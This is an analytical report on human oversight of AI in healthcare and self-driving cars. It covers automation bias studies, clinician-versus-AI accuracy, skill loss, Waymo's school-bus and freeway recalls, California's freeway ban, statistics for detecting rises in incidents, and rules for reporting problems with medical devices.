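Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in an AI's advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each image and led the radiologists to believe it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

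In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion / wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI / with a false AI finding |
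|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% / 19.8% | 63.3% / 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% / 24.8% | 60.0% / 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% / 45.5% | 63.3% / 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, although even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram results do not show how large the effect is in practice, because no patient's care depended on the ratings and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with AI systems in clinical use. Part of the gap also comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. But radiologists may be less watchful when errors are rare, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

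Readers may also relax when the AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Among cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But a missing flag may be harder to catch than a false one, because it gives the reader no spot to check.

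Wrong advice can also affect treatment when the diagnosis is right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging received incorrect estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they categorised the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A hospital that audited only the image ratings would miss these errors.

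Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Both groups could consult LLM advice on six written cases, but one group's advice contained serious errors in three of them. That group reasoned less accurately. Training therefore did not prevent the effect, though it may have reduced it. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

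Doctors may be too trusting of advice in general. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### AI alone compared with AI and a clinician

Even if clinicians miss many errors, their review is worthwhile if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to compare corrections with new errors. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, an LLM-based assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers.

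Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 |

The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. If all errors were equally harmful, patients would have been better off with CORA's answers alone. The physicians' review would benefit patients only if the errors they avoided were, on average, more than twice as harmful as those they added. Examination questions cannot show whether they were.

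In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly assigned half the group to use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the advantage of AI alone may now be greater.

Later trials tested ways to improve the collaboration. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 that researchers customised to work through a diagnosis with a clinician. The model gave its opinion either before or after the clinician gave theirs. Both methods improved on conventional resources, but collaboration did not clearly outperform AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

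These comparisons favour the AI because someone has already collected and written down the relevant facts. In a real consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask and may notice that a patient looks unwell. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks, not live conversations.

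A trial in heart disease gives better support for human review. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical LLM. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists usually identified these mistakes, that combining cardiologists with AMIE led to fewer errors overall, and that letting an LLM act alone seems premature. But the trial did not test AMIE alone, and the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed.

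### Lost skill and the return to manual care

If AI support makes doctors less skilled, they will be a weaker check on it and less able to work without it. The main evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

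The fall is large enough to matter, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other direct study of skill loss, but he selected the studies by himself and did not aim to be exhaustive.

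A loss of this size would not cancel the benefit of AI support as long as the software nearly always worked. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points, and doctors' unaided rate falls by 6. If the software is unavailable for 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about 86 more patients with it and in 3 fewer without it. But the 50 patients examined without the software would get a worse examination than before the hospital bought it.

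Staffing could cause a bigger problem during an outage. In the MASAI trial, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a screening service cut its reading staff to match, a software failure would leave the remaining radiologists with about 79% more work than usual. Screening can usually wait a few days, unlike emergency scans. Hospitals that save staff time with AI therefore need a plan for outages as well as skilled doctors.

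### What the remedies have achieved

Showing doctors how reliable each AI recommendation is can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

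The trial cannot show which of the two signals helped. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because LLMs trained on similar data could make the same natural errors.

Citations can make wrong answers more convincing. When Chanda's physicians were right and CORA was wrong, the physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. Citations also made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, so removing them would not clearly help. AI Consilium cites a study in which LLM-written explanations also made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

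Recording a doctor's judgement before showing the AI's answer did not reliably protect that judgement. All the physicians in Chanda's study did this, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so physicians might have abandoned more correct answers without this step. Recording the first answer does let a hospital measure how often the AI changes a doctor's mind, and whether the change was right.

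The best-supported arrangement is to send only some cases to a second person. In the MASAI trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

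A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so this result does not justify leaving low-risk mammograms without a human reader. Sorting cases by risk may also change how radiologists read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a radiologist whose list contains more cancers than usual may unconsciously change the threshold for calling an image suspicious.

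Regular practice without AI is a sensible response to skill loss, but its benefit is much less certain. Sánchez proposes checking clinicians' performance without AI and says the idea still needs testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI arrived and 820 from after. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 each in the three months after AI arrived, so one doctor would need about six years to perform the second 820. A department could pool its doctors' results, but it would then not know which of them had lost skill.

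### Whether a clinician must always be able to overrule

The main reason for always letting clinicians overrule an AI is that they may have information it lacks. A doctor may have heard that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, or may see that someone with a reassuring test result is seriously ill. Patients also need someone who can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard its output.

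The argument against clinician review is that clinicians also overrule the AI when it is right. If a system is more accurate than its reviewers at a narrow, well-tested task, having them reconsider every answer may add more errors than it removes, as it did with CORA. A general doctor who rechecked each retinal photograph might also make screening worse, although the trial of the autonomous system did not test this.

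The two positions conflict less if a clinician can overrule any result but does not have to review them all. The studies of AI alone mostly measure what happens when doctors reconsider an answer using the same facts as the AI, so they are weak evidence against overrides based on new information. Sánchez cites a recommendation that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's advice, and should record their reasons. This would help distinguish overrides based on new facts from those based on a hunch.

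Rules can also make cautious overrides easier than risky ones. In eye screening, a rule could let any doctor refer a patient whom the software had cleared, but require a specialist's agreement to cancel a referral. This would lead to some unnecessary appointments. Utah's agreement already works similarly. A pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a physician, but only a physician can approve a renewal that the AI has declined.

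## Monitoring by manufacturers and regulators after release

A clinician who overrules a wrong AI recommendation protects one patient, but the software will make the same mistake with the next similar patient. Likewise, a passenger who stops a driverless taxi before it enters a closed lane does not keep the taxi behind from entering it. Because the software does not change during use, a fault remains in every copy until the manufacturer finds it, corrects it in a new version and, where the law requires, gets that version approved. Someone therefore has to collect incident reports from all the places the software is used and notice when incidents share a cause.

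### From incident to correction

Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses stemmed from a software update dated 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problems around school buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

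Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October not to wait for its next scheduled release, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

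The recall therefore came after the repair, and the gap can be much longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed in May 2025, covers software older than a November 2024 release. The date of a recall doesn't reliably show when a company found or fixed a fault.

Eight weeks passed between the first known school bus case and the last update. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week that autumn, so they covered roughly 16 million miles in that time, and the fault was present for most of those miles.

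On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

The later incidents do not prove that the update failed, because they may have other causes, such as the wrong answer that a remote agent gave in Austin in January. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being ticketed.

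### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's main source of routine data is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash that meets certain criteria if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, whereas the previous version required a first report within one day and another within ten, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

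The order requires reports only of crashes, so it does not cover a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. This affects how quickly the agency learns of a problem. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a crash report led the agency to open an investigation five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school bus investigation began with a media report and opened 25 days after a car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

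Most of the detailed outside evidence came from Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025, Tanya Topka (2025) of NHTSA cited 19 incidents that the district had documented. By late January the district had counted 23, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the incidents had continued after the recall. The cameras let the district check Waymo's remedy without relying on Waymo's data, but few other kinds of traffic violation are recorded this way.

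Federal officials have started to look at more than crashes. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency also plans a rulemaking that would identify measures for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving, according to the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda.

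### Event recorders and in-service reports in Europe

Under the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must report within a month any serious occurrence that they need to remedy, and must report on their vehicles' performance every year. The UN's draft regulation would similarly require prompt reports of serious events and periodic reports on the fleet.

Investigators also need records from the individual car. New cars in the EU carry an event data recorder, which saves details such as speed and braking for the few seconds around a crash. Level 3 cars have a second recorder that logs when the automated system was on, when it issued a takeover request and when it began a minimal risk manoeuvre. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the person or the system was driving and how the car moved. Neither recorder saves camera images, so investigators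 depend on the manufacturer to find out why the software missed an obstacle.

European manufacturers have to look for problems instead of only waiting for complaints, an advantage over a system that relies on crash reports. But few fully driverless vehicles operate in Europe, so the reporting rules have had little use so far.

### The California freeway ban

Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving twice in 2026 after incidents involving closed lanes. The first restriction followed the Phoenix incidents in April and lasted until the company had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. The second followed the Bay Area incidents in May. A software update in June was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways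 again* (Holt, 2026) reported at the end of July that public freeway service was returning.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 9 November (5 November in some reports), three cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way.

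California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November.

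Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, to "evaluate our performance", according to a spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns how the cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of them. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The second concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents and said it was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,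 Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November, the only measure in place was to keep the cars off freeways.

Restricting where a car drives is often the fastest correction, because it needs no new driving software. In the spring, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps to keep its cars away from flooded roads. NHTSA accepted these changes as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the permanent one.

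| | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| First known event in the recall report | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
| Software update finished | 17 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
| Incidents after the update | Most of those NHTSA identified | 11 between 1 October and 9 November 2026 |
| Official response to them | NHTSA query on 6 November 2026 | State ban on 11 November 2026 |

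California acted within six weeks of the first October incident, whereas NHTSA took nearly a year to open its query. California issues the permits that Waymo needs and can restrict them at once if it finds an imminent hazard. NHTSA issues no permits and usually has to build a case that a vehicle has a safety defect. Keeping taxis off freeways is also easier than keeping them away from school buses, because a taxi can take a slower route but cannot avoid streets where a school bus might stop.

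Waymo's best argument against the ban is its overall safety record. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If passengers switch to ordinary taxis for freeway trips, the ban could cause more crashes than it prevents.

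But a crash rate averaged over all driving is a poor measure of a danger concentrated in one place. A few entries into construction zones barely change a rate measured over many millions of miles, even though they expose the people working there to a car approaching at speed. The repeated failures are also evidence that Waymo's corrections were inadequate, whatever its average crash rate. Temporarily barring the cars from one type of road was a reasonable response, though it would be harder to justify if it lasted long after Waymo had produced good evidence of a fix.

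The state has set no date for lifting the ban. It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has not said how many lane closures they must handle correctly. If the ban applied until Waymo could be 95% confident that its cars made no more than one error per 1,000 closures, they would have to handle about 3,000 closures without an error. Test tracks and freeway driving with a specialist could provide these closures, as long as they were realistic and varied.

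### How many events reveal a change

Monitoring is harder when no single incident reveals the cause and analysts have only a count of incidents. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a certain type of event normally happens once per 10 million miles. Over ten weeks the fleet drives 40 million miles, so the company should expect four events, or eight if an update doubles the rate.

Random variation makes these two situations hard to tell apart. If events are independent and the expected number is λ, the probability of at least k events is

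P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ)λⁱ/i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

If an average of four events occur every ten weeks (λ = 4), the probability of eight or more in a ten-week period is about 5%. A company that investigated whenever it saw at least eight events would therefore have about a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period. If the average doubled to eight (λ = 8), the probability of eight or more would be only 55%, so the company would miss the increase almost half the time.

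| Events needed to raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at the old rate | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 28% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 11% |

A higher threshold may still be necessary, because companies track many types of event. If a company tracked 20 types with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it would get about one false alarm every ten weeks. Collecting data for longer helps, but the company would need 33 weeks of data to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5%. By then, a company that issued a new version every six weeks would have issued five more after the faulty one.

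The calculation also assumes that events happen independently, but several cars can drive into the same badly marked closure. The 13 entries into construction zones in Waymo's June recall report happened on only three days. If events always came in pairs, the chance of eight or more in ten weeks, at the old average of four, would rise from 5% to 14%. Analysts should therefore count the closures involved as well as the cars that entered them.

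Companies can often act much sooner by examining individual events. Engineers may be able to use the log of a single car that drives past a school bus to find exactly which calculation went wrong, and can then replay the situation with the old and new software. Waymo found the cause of its school bus problem this way within weeks. Counting events matters more for faults that look like ordinary bad luck, such as a slight increase in rear-end collisions.

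### Missing reports and missing miles

Under-reporting makes a rise in the event rate harder to detect, even if the share of events reported stays constant. If only half of the events in the example reached the company, it would expect two reports at the old rate and four at the doubled rate. An alarm set at five reports would have about the same 5% chance of going off if the rate had not changed, but only a 37% chance of going off if the rate had doubled.

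Changes in reporting are a worse problem because they can be mistaken for changes in safety. If a viral video led people to report every violation instead of half of them, the count would double even though the cars were no more dangerous. Companies with better sensors and data links can also look less safe than their competitors because they detect more minor crashes. NHTSA warns that its crash totals can include several reports of the same crash, and that what companies report depends on how much data they can access.

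Event counts are also hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Waymo's mileage doubled from about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 to more than 4 million in February 2026, so its count of almost any event should have doubled too if the risk per mile stayed the same. NHTSA's crash data do not include the miles each company drove. Some companies publish their mileage, but total mileage is not always the right measure. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in April and May and 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update reduced the risk per closure without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

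Regulators also depend heavily on the company they are checking. Waymo owns its cars, stores their recordings and employs the engineers who determine what went wrong, so it has far better evidence about a crash than an ordinary carmaker has about a customer's. But if the company fails to detect an event or classifies it wrongly, regulators may never learn of it. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash showed why regulators need independent evidence, such as police reports, school bus cameras and road crews' own records.

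### Adverse event reports for medical devices

US medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors and patients may choose whether to report.

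The system works only if someone connects the harm with the device. This is likely when an insulin pump stops but much less likely when diagnostic software misses a disease. Suppose a hospital's new scanner lowers the software's detection rate from 90% to 80%. If 50 of the hospital's patients have cancer each year, missed cancers rise from five to ten. Several different doctors may discover the five extra cases a year or more later, and none of them has reason to suspect the software.

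Studies suggest that the FDA's public database of medical device reports provides little information about AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports, and more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other devices may be safe, or their errors may go unnoticed. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and judged that 108 might involve the AI, but 148 contained too little information to tell.

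Recalls are slightly more informative because manufacturers must state a reason. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 authorised devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls this early suggest that testing before release missed faults, although manufacturers that monitor their devices well may also find faults sooner.

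In February 2026, a Reuters investigation examined reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between then and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly happened when the system showed an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after surgeons damaged an artery, and both have sued.

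The increase is large enough to need an explanation, but it does not show that the AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and surgeons can damage an artery without any error by the navigation system. The public data also omit the number of operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, injuries could rise tenfold even if the AI added no risk. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries. An investigator could test for a link by comparing the recorded instrument positions with the patients' scans and running both software versions on the same data.

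The FDA has considered more active monitoring. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI devices include in their applications a plan for monitoring performance. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure such devices' performance in everyday use, including which data to collect, how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new duties. If a device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer may use data on its everyday performance to decide when to change the software and to judge whether a change worked.

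The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device throughout its lifetime. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within ten and a serious threat to public health within two. They must also report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This rule could reveal a gradual decline in performance that no single report would show. However, it depends on reliable counts of incidents and uses, and for diagnostic software, someone must also establish which answers were wrong.

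Hospitals could supply that evidence by checking a random sample of the software's results against later diagnoses. This takes staff time, and a small hospital may see too few cases of a disease to notice a change in accuracy. Pooling results from several hospitals would help, as long as analysts also looked at each site separately, since a new scanner might affect results at only one of them.

### Confidentiality and the burden of reporting

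Companies have good reasons to object to some reporting rules. A one-day deadline can force them to report before they know what happened. Duplicate reports of the same crash add work and inflate the totals. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the 2025 version of NHTSA's order no longer requires companies to report crashes that another company has already reported, or to file a monthly report when they have nothing to disclose. These changes save work and probably lose little safety information.

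A detailed crash report may reveal how a company's software works or identify an injured person. The law firm Buchalter, in *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), explains that companies could claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA still sees this information, so the claim does not prevent it from investigating.

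Keeping incident data confidential prevents outsiders from checking NHTSA's work. Without the software version, researchers cannot compare crashes before and after an update. In the Waymo school bus query, NHTSA said that most incidents came after the update but marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), so parents cannot tell whether "most" means a dozen incidents or several hundred. Companies have also refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

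Regulators could publish more and still protect trade secrets. For each software version, a company could disclose the miles driven, the number of encounters with relevant situations, such as stopped school buses or closed lanes, and the number of violations. None of these figures reveals how the software makes decisions. They could embarrass a company whose update had failed, but road workers, parents and competing manufacturers can use them.
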